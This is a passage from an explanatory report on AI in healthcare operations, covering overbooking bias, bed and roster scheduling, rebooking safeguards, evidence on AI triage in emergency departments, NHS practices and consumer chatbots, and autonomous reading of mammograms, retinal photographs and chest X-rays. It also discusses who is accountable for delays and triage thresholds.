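Removing postcode, marital status and employment from the data still left a racial gap in waiting times, because a patient's record of missed visits also correlates with race. Changing the scheduling objective reduced the gap more, with almost no loss of efficiency. Apparently many schedules are nearly as efficient as the best one, and the standard objective does not measure who waits in each.

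The study measured waiting times but did not measure anyone's health. It is plausible, but less certain, that longer waits lead to worse care. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) describes a possible vicious cycle in which double-booking leads patients to miss more visits, so the software double-books them again. Patients who share a slot may also get rushed visits.

Independent confirmation is limited. The paper by Shanklin and colleagues shares authors with the original and reuses its results, so it is not a replication. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* analysed 42,795 patients at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and found that both no-shows and waits of over an hour varied with income and the number of caregivers. This matches the pattern but does not isolate overbooking as the cause.

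The race-aware objective may also worry a hospital's lawyers because it uses race explicitly. Shanklin and colleagues think a ban on using race is less likely for scheduling than for diagnosis, though they acknowledge that the law varies by place and use. Ignoring race also carries a legal risk. Professors Hoffman and Podgurski argue that unintentional discrimination of this kind may violate federal civil rights law, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review.

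A clinic can avoid much of the problem by using the scores only to help people attend. Mace (2021) reports in *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* that UCSF considered Epic's model for overbooking, but decided to use no-show predictions only for reminders, outreach and rides. No-shows fell by an average of 9% in 12 departments, although the pilot had no control group. Flagel's review includes better evidence from a randomised study at a safety-net health system (one that serves many poor and uninsured patients), where schedulers phoned patients at high predicted risk of missing appointments. No-shows among Black patients fell from 42% to 36%, and the racial gap narrowed. When scores are used this way, a wrong one leads to an unnecessary phone call instead of a half-hour wait. Given how weakly Epic's model performed in Texas, it is hard to see why a clinic would use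 it for overbooking instead.

### Operating theatres, beds and staff

An operating list commits a surgeon, an anaesthetist, a room and often a bed afterwards, so a bad change is harder to undo. *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (2026) describes a surgical scheduling model by Kayvanfar and colleagues that shares patients fairly among surgeons, limits overtime and names backup surgeons in case of cancellations. A model like this can propose a good list, but the surgeon may know relevant facts that were not entered into it, such as why a patient with diabetes should go first. Software could reasonably swap two similar cases on its own a week ahead, but a person should approve any change on the morning of surgery, when patients have already fasted.

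Assigning beds matters more than booking appointments, because the bed determines which nurses watch the patient and how closely. People may not assign beds fairly when there are too few. *Rationing by Race* (Singh and Venkataramani, 2022) studied 107,000 admissions to a large health system and found that deaths in hospital rose for Black patients, but not for White patients, as hospitals reached capacity. The study covers care under scarcity in general, not just bed assignment, but it is still a reason to doubt that a human bed manager guarantees equal treatment, and a reason not to train software to copy past assignments.

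A sensible division of work would have the clinician state what the patient needs, such as heart monitoring or isolation, and the software choose among the free beds that provide it. The software could not move anyone to a lower level of care. If no suitable bed were free, it would pass the decision to a clinician, because deciding who goes without is a clinical judgement.

Staff rosters affect every patient on a ward at once. *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (2025) compared computed rosters with a department's actual ones over six months. The actual rosters covered 77% to 97% of clinic shifts and 68% to 100% of procedure shifts, depending on the month. The computed ones covered every shift and spread the work more evenly. But the optimiser was required to fill every shift, so the result shows only that a complete roster was possible on paper, not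 that everyone would have turned up. Managers can publish such rosters weeks ahead, which leaves ample time to review them.

### When a date becomes a clinical decision

Suppose a scan finds a small shadow on a patient's lung and the radiologist wants another scan in three months. The scanner breaks down, and the software postpones the appointment by six weeks. If the shadow is cancer, the diagnosis comes six weeks late. Nobody sees an error, because the patient still has an appointment and the clinic's calendar looks full and orderly.

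A scheduling error can contribute to a patient's death. In 2022 a patient with a history of substance use and suicidal thoughts missed a visit at a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) facility in Columbus, Ohio. A software error in the new record system kept the missed visit out of the queue that staff used for rebooking. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks after the missed visit, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024). The inspectors also criticised the patient's mental health care, so the software was one cause among several. Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reports that the same record system had earlier sent more than 11,000 clinical orders at a site in Spokane, Washington, to an "unknown queue", harming at least 149 veterans. This was ordinary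 software, but an AI agent in charge of rebooking could also fail without staff noticing.

A few rules would let software do most of the rebooking while keeping delays visible:

- The clinician orders the visit with a date range, say ten to fourteen weeks from now, and the software moves it freely within that range.
- The range stays fixed when the visit moves, so that three delays of two weeks cannot add up to six unnoticed.
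- The software cancels nothing until it has offered the patient a replacement within the range. If it has none to offer, it escalates to a named person the same day.
- A missed visit stays open until the patient has a new date or a clinician closes the case, and someone regularly checks the totals against each other. This check could have caught the error in Columbus.

The date range is the weak point because clinicians in a hurry will accept whatever default the software displays. A clinic therefore needs separate defaults for a lung scan and a routine skin check.

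### Who answers for a delay

These rules also make it easier to trace a harmful delay to the person who could have prevented it. If the visit took place within the range but the range was too wide, the clinician who set it should answer for the delay, along with whoever wrote the default. If no slot existed within the range, the cause was a lack of capacity, which neither the doctor nor the software could fix, because managers and funders decide how many clinics to run.

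The deployer should answer for the objective, even if it kept the developer's settings. UCSF refused to overbook, which shows that a hospital can reject a use its supplier offers. The developer should answer when the software fails to do what the clinic configured it to do, for example when a missed visit never reaches the queue.

After the death in Columbus, the VA Office of Inspector General addressed all five of its recommendations to VA officials and none to Oracle, which supplied the scheduling software. An inspector general oversees the department, not its contractors. The office asked the Deputy Secretary to set up monitoring of the software and the facility's director to review the care that the patient's clinicians gave. The VA could hold Oracle to account through their contract. In 2023 it renegotiated the contract so that Oracle owes it larger credits for missing performance requirements,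 Healthcare Dive reports. Patients and their families don't receive those credits.

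## Can AI decide how urgently a patient is seen?

Software can safely move an appointment within a date range only if the range suits the patient's illness. A mistake in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, can do much more harm than an awkward appointment time. The evidence for AI triage is weakest where the software operates with the least human oversight. Some general practices in England already let software triage patients and book them in with no staff involved, and consumer chatbots tell people how soon to see a doctor without a clinician checking the advice. In the American emergency departments that have tested AI triage most thoroughly, nurses still make the decision.

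### What the software knows and who can catch its mistakes

| | Emergency department | Telephone or online request to a clinic | Consumer chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Vital signs, age, main complaint, known illnesses | The patient's own description, sometimes the medical record | Whatever the user types |
| Has a professional seen the patient? | Yes, a nurse | No | No |
| Who can catch a rating that is too low? | The nurse, or staff in the waiting room | Staff, if anyone reads the request; otherwise the patient | The user or the user's family |

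An emergency nurse can overrule a low urgency rating because the patient looks grey and is sweating, but someone reading a web form can't see those signs. A chatbot can't see them either, and it can't put anyone in a queue, so it affects patients only by influencing whether they seek care or stay at home.

### How a threshold trades missed emergencies for false alarms

American emergency departments mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. According to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023), severely abnormal vital signs suggest level 1 or 2, and staff see those patients within minutes. For other patients, the nurse chooses from levels 3 to 5 by estimating how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, they will need. A sprained ankle that needs only an X-ray would be level 4. The scale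 relies heavily on intuition, so two nurses may rate the same patient differently.

Undertriage means rating a patient less urgent than the patient is, and overtriage means the opposite. Triage software usually calculates a score for each patient, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient counts as urgent. Suppose a group of practices receives 1,000 online requests in a day, and 50 of these patients need an appointment that day. With made-up but plausible numbers, the same model could give any of these results:

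| Threshold | Urgent patients rated urgent | Urgent patients missed (undertriage) | Non-urgent patients rated urgent (overtriage) | Total rated urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 35 | 15 | 40 | 75 |
| Moderate | 42 | 8 | 108 | 150 |
| Loose | 46 | 4 | 254 | 300 |
| Very loose | 49 | 1 | 551 | 600 |

With the loose threshold instead of the moderate one, the model finds four more urgent patients and rates another 146 people urgent unnecessarily. If we ignore queues for now, the change is worthwhile only if missing one urgent patient does more harm than about 37 unnecessary urgent appointments. A person has to decide whether it does, because more data about the model can't answer that question.

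Published error rates are hard to compare because some studies divide by urgent patients and others by all patients. With the strict threshold, the software undertriages 15 patients, which is 30% of the 50 urgent patients but only 1.5% of all 1,000 patients.

### Emergency departments: software advises the nurse

The largest body of data on this question comes from TriageGO, a tool that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) describes how models trained for each site estimate the patient's chances of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and the reasons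 for it within seconds and can choose a different level, so this is an AI-assisted decision.

Researchers compared about 175,000 visits from the six months before and the six months after the launch at each site. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The number in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed. So nurses mainly moved patients out of level 3, where waits are longest, and into fast-track areas. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those minutes to the tool.

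Shorter stays don't show that the ratings were right. The median stay would still have fallen if nurses had sent a few patients with heart attacks to the fast track. The paper is an economic evaluation, so it measures patient flow and money. Patient outcomes are covered in an earlier study of the same sites. Some of the paper's authors work for Danaher, a diagnostics company. The estimated rise in the departments' operating margin was $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. On either estimate, a crowded hospital earns more when patients leave sooner, which gives its managers a financial reason to favour low ratings.

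Human triage is an imperfect standard for judging AI, because nurses and physicians often disagree. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses and physicians assigned the same urgency level to only 53% of about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians in 76% of cases and Grok 3 in 47%. Both models are now old, and the physicians may sometimes have been wrong. The two models' agreement rates were further apart than those of the nurses and the better model, so one product's result is a poor guide to another's.

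### Online requests: software sends the patient somewhere

*AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that English general practices received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. Most practices have staff read them. Final decisions remain subject to human review and fully automated triage is not yet widespread, according to Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, a plan for evaluating these AI tools in the National Health Service (NHS).

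AI already decides how urgently some NHS patients are seen. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, which promotes new products within the health service, describes Rapid Health's Smart Triage as fully autonomous. Patients answer structured questions, and the software rates their urgency and books the appointment without any action by staff. More than a million patients can book this way through the NHS App, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026).

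An NHS-funded evaluation followed one practice in Surrey that adopted Smart Triage. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reports that waits for pre-bookable appointments fell from 11 days to three and that same-day appointments fell by 69%. The drop in same-day appointments may mean that receptionists had been giving them to people who could safely wait, or that the software told some urgent patients to wait. To find out which, someone would have to check what happened to the patients who no longer got a same-day appointment.

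The NHS App is also getting a triage tool. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* says the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all app users by April 2028. The tool asks patients questions, then either directs them to a service, such as a pharmacy or self-care, or passes the details to clinicians. An NHS blog post says the app's triage will include clinical review, but it is unclear whether a clinician will look at a case before the tool sends the patient to a pharmacy. If no clinician does, the decision to send the patient there is AI-initiated.

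In the pilot, at a practice in Sussex, 29% fewer people queued on the phone. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England hasn't published how many patients used the tool, or whether callers had simply moved to the app. A shorter phone queue also doesn't show that the tool rated urgency correctly.

Few studies check the ratings, and those that do concern older technology. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies with real patients and found four, all of rule-based tools without machine learning or generative AI. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and overtriage from 8% to 29%, but each study defined these terms differently. A Finnish tool was rated 97.6% "safe" despite 17.2% undertriage, because its evaluators counted most of the undertriage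 as safe. A Dutch study recruited 4,456 users but compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them.

None of the four studies followed patients to see whether they came to harm. The three that Alamoudi and colleagues could combine included 1,303 patients in total, whereas Rwanda's national service alone provided nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023.

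### Chatbots with no clinic behind them

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on health, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 short descriptions of patients and ran each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. In 33 of the 64 clear emergencies (52%), it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department.

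Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health did not undertriage any patient. It seems to have handled textbook emergencies well and failed when the danger was in how the illness was likely to progress. In one asthma case, its answer mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood but discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

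*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on only the basic version of each of the same emergency vignettes. With the original prompt, the models undertriaged 17% of the time. When the prompt sounded like a patient and the models could answer freely, this rose to 50%. But all of those "undertriaged" answers told the patient to get care the same day, which the scorers had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no closer option. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, as a doctor on the phone might.

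So the failures were real, but the scale overstated them. The patient in the asthma vignette, for example, had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief and should not be waiting for an afternoon appointment. The companies have since released newer models, so neither 52% nor 17% is a current error rate.

Other tests give a mixed picture:

- In Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS's own online symptom checker missed one. Five cases are far too few to rank them.
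- Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, reached the conclusion in their title about a chatbot built for physicians.
- *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested a health assistant on 772 simulated cases. It undertriaged 6.9% of urgent cases and missed the study's target, which required being confident that the rate was below 5%. Overtriage was 11%, well inside its 30% limit, so a looser threshold might have met both targets.
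- *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 undertriaged emergencies, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in every one. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of them.

Vignettes are good for comparing models and finding out what changes their answers. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient with suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but in none when the message also included normal blood results. Watching ordinary use would not have revealed this, because no two patients send the same message.

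Vignette studies are poor at predicting how many real patients will come to harm. A vignette's author has already decided which symptoms matter and described them precisely. Real users leave things out, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a controlled study in which people misapplied even correct advice, so vignettes may make chatbots look safer than they are. The studies may also make chatbots look less safe than they are, because a chatbot can question a real patient before it gives advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues barred ChatGPT Health from asking follow-up questions, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues scored only a single reply to each message. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls real-world triage the decisive test and thinks human clinicians are currently better at it.

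Few studies report triage accuracy by patient group. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients in the clear cases, but the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed compared accuracy between groups, although some had collected the data to do so. A clinic that buys a triage tool today will therefore probably have to make this comparison itself.

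### Should AI be allowed to raise urgency but not lower it?

Missing an emergency is usually worse than seeing someone unnecessarily, so one possible compromise is to let software raise a patient's urgency by itself but allow only a person to lower it.

The rule does reduce undertriage. Suppose a nurse would miss 10 of the 50 urgent patients in the earlier example, and the software at its moderate threshold would miss eight. If their errors were unrelated, only one or two patients would be missed by both. The real number would be higher, because a patient who plays down chest pain can cause both to underrate the urgency.

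When same-day appointments are limited, a looser threshold can leave more urgent patients without one. Suppose the practices have 150 same-day appointments and fill them in order of arrival from everyone the software rates urgent. At the moderate threshold, all 42 of the urgent patients it finds get an appointment. At the loose threshold, the software rates 300 people urgent, so only about 23 of the 46 who are actually urgent get one. At the very loose threshold, only about 12 of 49 do. Although the software misses only one urgent patient at that threshold, about 38 go without an appointment that day, compared with eight at the moderate threshold.

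Practices can limit this damage by filling appointments in order of score instead of arrival, or by having a nurse check the raised cases and lower some of them. At three minutes each, 300 checks would take 15 hours of nursing time. Software that can only raise urgency still makes some people wait longer, because moving one patient up moves others back, even when the decision is correct. The rule therefore also needs a limit on how many patients the software may raise before it alerts a manager, and a maximum wait for those it doesn't raise.

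A randomised study in England is testing something close to this rule. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), a trial registry entry, describes the plan. At least 20 practices turn on an AI feature in PATCHS, their online request system, and at least 20 others keep using PATCHS without it. The feature flags urgent and emergency requests for staff and tells those patients what to do, such as going to the emergency department. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that practices complete late. This is a much better test than counting correct flags, because staff decide which requests count as urgent, so the measure includes patients the software missed, who may have waited behind the flagged ones. The study was due to finish in April 2026, and the entry lists no results.

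How well the rule works depends on the setting. It suits practices where staff read every request anyway, because the software only changes the order in which they read them. It would also preserve most of what TriageGO achieved, since it was nurses who moved patients to lower levels.

Applying the rule to a fully autonomous tool such as Smart Triage would remove most of the labour saving, because at the moderate threshold a person would have to look at the 850 patients whom the software did not rate urgent. A narrower rule would require a person's approval only when the software would send a patient away without an appointment. The check matters more for patients sent to self-care because, unlike those with a booking in three days, they may not meet a clinician.

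The rule makes little sense for a consumer chatbot, because no one is there to lower the urgency it assigns. If it could never advise staying at home, it would send everybody to a doctor. ChatGPT Health already told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to get more care than they needed, usually a doctor's visit.

### Who answers for the threshold, the queue and the patient nobody saw

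As with scheduling software, the deployer should answer for the threshold it uses, and the developer for whether the tool performs as described at that threshold. Before switching the tool on, a practice should write down how many urgent patients it expects the tool to miss per 1,000 and why it accepts that number. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality, advises hospitals to ask vendors about known failure modes and to compare the tool's performance in use with the vendor's figures. It also suggests that hospitals add AI-related categories to their incident-reporting systems. Without them, staff may record only a long wait when the tool has rated a patient's urgency too low.

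The threshold and the number of appointments have to match, so the same manager should control both. If two doctors are off sick, the manager can find cover, or tighten the threshold and accept more missed cases. The software shouldn't make that choice by becoming stricter on busy days without anyone being told. A nurse or doctor who follows a reasonable rating shouldn't be blamed for a shortage of appointments, though clinicians have some reason to worry. The Next Web reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in June 2026 that doctors and the NHS could be sued over mistakes made by AI tools.

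Errors are hardest to trace when nobody saw the patient. If software sends someone to a pharmacy and that person dies at home, the practice may never connect the two events. It can look for such cases by phoning a sample of the patients the software sent elsewhere and checking which of them went to hospital within a week. It should also follow up patients the software told to go to hospital. In one American study that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, 53% of the patients a COVID-19 tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them probably didn't need to, but finding out would require asking them.

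The company behind a consumer chatbot is both developer and deployer, and only it and the user have a record of the advice. The company usually doesn't know what happened to the user afterwards. Brown and Yamoah describe symptom chatbots run by mobile phone operators and health platforms in Ghana, where the chatbot's advice may be a patient's main basis for deciding whether to seek care at all. These companies could at least ask users a day later whether they got help, and publish the results.

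Other patients go unseen because they never reach the software. Younger, richer and better-educated people use online consultations more, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care*. Shaw and colleagues mention forms that time out before patients can finish them. In a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse, only 49% of respondents were willing to use the NHS App's triage tool. NHS England promises that patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways. That helps only if the practice reserves enough appointments for people who phone or walk in, and the practice should answer for how many it reserves.

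## Can AI read a scan without a clinician?

AI can already check eye images for disease in people with diabetes without a doctor reviewing the result, and American clinics have been able to use it this way since 2018. European regulators have also certified software that reports some chest X-rays and mammograms as normal without a clinician, but there is less evidence for those uses. For other scans, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, still reads each image, though software may decide when, and whether a second radiologist reads it too.

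A hospital can therefore give imaging software three different powers:

| What the software decides | Who still reads the image | What a mistake does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order of the reading queue | A radiologist, as before | Delays the report |
| How many people read the image | One radiologist instead of two | Removes a second chance to spot the disease |
| The result | Nobody | Gives the patient a wrong result |

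All three are AI-initiated decisions, even the first two, where a radiologist still reads the image.

### Moving a scan up the queue

Software that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue can shorten the wait for a report, but a faster report doesn't always help the patient. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested this in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested from five NHS hospital trusts. The software analysed every X-ray, but moved abnormal-looking ones up the queue only on randomly chosen days.

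On those days the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. That gain may be overstated, since reordering the queue creates no extra reading time and the flagged X-rays may have been read ahead of X-rays from other days. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, that the bottleneck was everything after the report, such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers read the X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

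Queue priority probably matters more for emergencies. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which prioritisation shortened the wait for a stroke report by an average of 20.5 minutes. Software that reordered the queue cut waits by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification.

As in triage, a patient whose abnormality the software misses can end up waiting behind flagged patients, so unflagged scans need a maximum wait. False alarms also take up reading time. Radiologist Curtis Langlotz said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that triage software can slow radiology down because someone has to work out which detections are real. In LungIMPACT, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing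 to act on in 21,511.

### Deciding how many radiologists read a mammogram

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software decided whether a second radiologist was needed (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

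In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell into each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the images themselves. Transpara failed to process 342 examinations, and these went to standard double reading, so the failures led to more human checking.

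The trial's main question was whether screening would miss more cancers without a second reader. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
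| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

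Under the AI arrangement, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the true difference could lie between 35% lower and 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the arrangement narrowly met that standard.

The sensitivity figures may overstate the benefit of AI. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, but some might never have caused trouble, and finding those raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Reassuringly, the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade early tumours did not increase. The next round of screening should show how many of the extra cancers were simply found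 sooner.

MASAI is good evidence for letting software remove one of two readers, but not both, since a radiologist read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to adopt MASAI's method. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which studied past mammograms, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received Transpara's top score, in both an older and a newer version of the software. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have had a single reader. Some of these cancers grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at screening, but a low score doesn't rule out cancer.

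### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the patient notices. Treatment for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken at a primary care clinic.

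The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics in 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye got four hours of training, then followed a fixed procedure:

1. The operator took two photographs of each eye with one specified camera.
2. The software checked the quality of the photographs, and the operator tried again if they weren't good enough.
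3. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the pupils with eye drops and started over.
4. The software reported that it had detected more than mild disease, that it had not, or that the images were still inadequate.

Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the software's result. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and denied IDx access to it until the data were final.

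Researchers could fully analyse 819 participants, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The software's sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. It flagged 238 people, 65 of them wrongly, and cleared 581, of whom 25 had more than mild disease. Most of the people it missed had less severe cases. It caught all 16 people with the most advanced form and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. When the thickness scan was also used to identify threats to sight, it caught 47 of 51.

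An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter comparison and partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff. A hospital buying other imaging software should expect a similar drop in performance between the developer's test set and an ordinary clinic.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency authorised for use without a clinician's interpretation. The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

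Later studies suggest that this kind of screening reaches more people and that other products can do it too. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%. It also cites a test of a competitor, EyeArt, which caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 screening episodes in England. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. However, screening only saves a patient's sight if those who test positive then see an eye doctor and get treated.

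### Why eye screening was a good place to start

IDx-DR checks only for diabetic eye disease that is more than mild, so a negative result doesn't mean the eye is healthy. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the other six had glaucoma. A clinic can accept this limitation if it tells patients what the test doesn't check for.

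The fixed camera procedure kept the software's inputs close to those it was designed for, and the quality check allowed it to withhold a result. It gave no result for 33 of 852 people, about 4%. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic has to send patients without a result for an examination rather than assume they are healthy. When Digital Diagnostics wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it paired the camera with a new version of the software and ran another trial at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

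The action that follows a positive result is also mild. An eye doctor examines the patient before treating anything, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary visit. A patient whose disease is missed should be tested again a year later, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for that to help. In the break-even test, the burden of insisting on a human reader (w) was large, because many patients would have had no examination without the AI.

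### Reporting chest X-rays as normal

A chest X-ray is harder because the software has to rule out everything from a collapsed lung to a small tumour before it can call the image normal. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports only the X-rays it is most confident are normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In 2022 it became the first product to receive European certification for autonomous chest X-ray analysis, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. When software only drafts a report that a radiologist must approve, the radiologist is still making an AI-assisted decision. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, received "breakthrough" status from the FDA in 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

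For *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran ChestLink on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. ChestLink would have reported 130 of the 1,529 as normal. Of those, 120 were normal and ten had some abnormality, which was critical in one case. The 120 correct reports would have removed 7.8% of all the X-rays from the radiologists' work.

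The original radiology reports missed 39 of 597 critical cases, while ChestLink missed one of 617. But ChestLink labelled more than nine in ten X-rays as abnormal, including 309 of the 429 normal ones. Any reader who did that would miss very little, so the study doesn't show that ChestLink reads X-rays better than radiologists do. It does suggest that the X-rays ChestLink labels normal rarely contain critical findings, though the true rate is uncertain because there were only 130 of them.

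The share of X-rays that software can clear depends heavily on how many patients are healthy. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, from the Radiological Society of North America, gives 11.6% for the Danish outpatients. In a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, the software cleared 36.4% of the normal ones and missed no critical finding, according to an Oxipit press release (2022). If 90% of a clinic's X-rays were normal, that would remove about a third of its reading. Oxipit's advertised range of 15% to 40% therefore seems plausible for primary care but too high for a hospital like those in Denmark.

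A much larger test used a different product, Annalise CXR. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran it for a year at five NHS sites without letting its output affect anyone's care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, about 20%. Experts who reviewed its disagreements with the radiologists found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues report this as 0.05% of all X-rays, but a hospital considering autonomous reporting needs the rate among the X-rays classified as normal, since nobody would read them. That rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

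Whether that is acceptable depends on what the radiologists would do with the time saved. If reading a normal X-ray takes a minute, 400 of them take nearly seven hours, so the hospital would be accepting one significant miss to save roughly a day of a radiologist's time. That could be a good exchange if the radiologist spent the day on CT scans that had been waiting for weeks, but not if the hospital just employed fewer radiologists.

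### What radiologists object to

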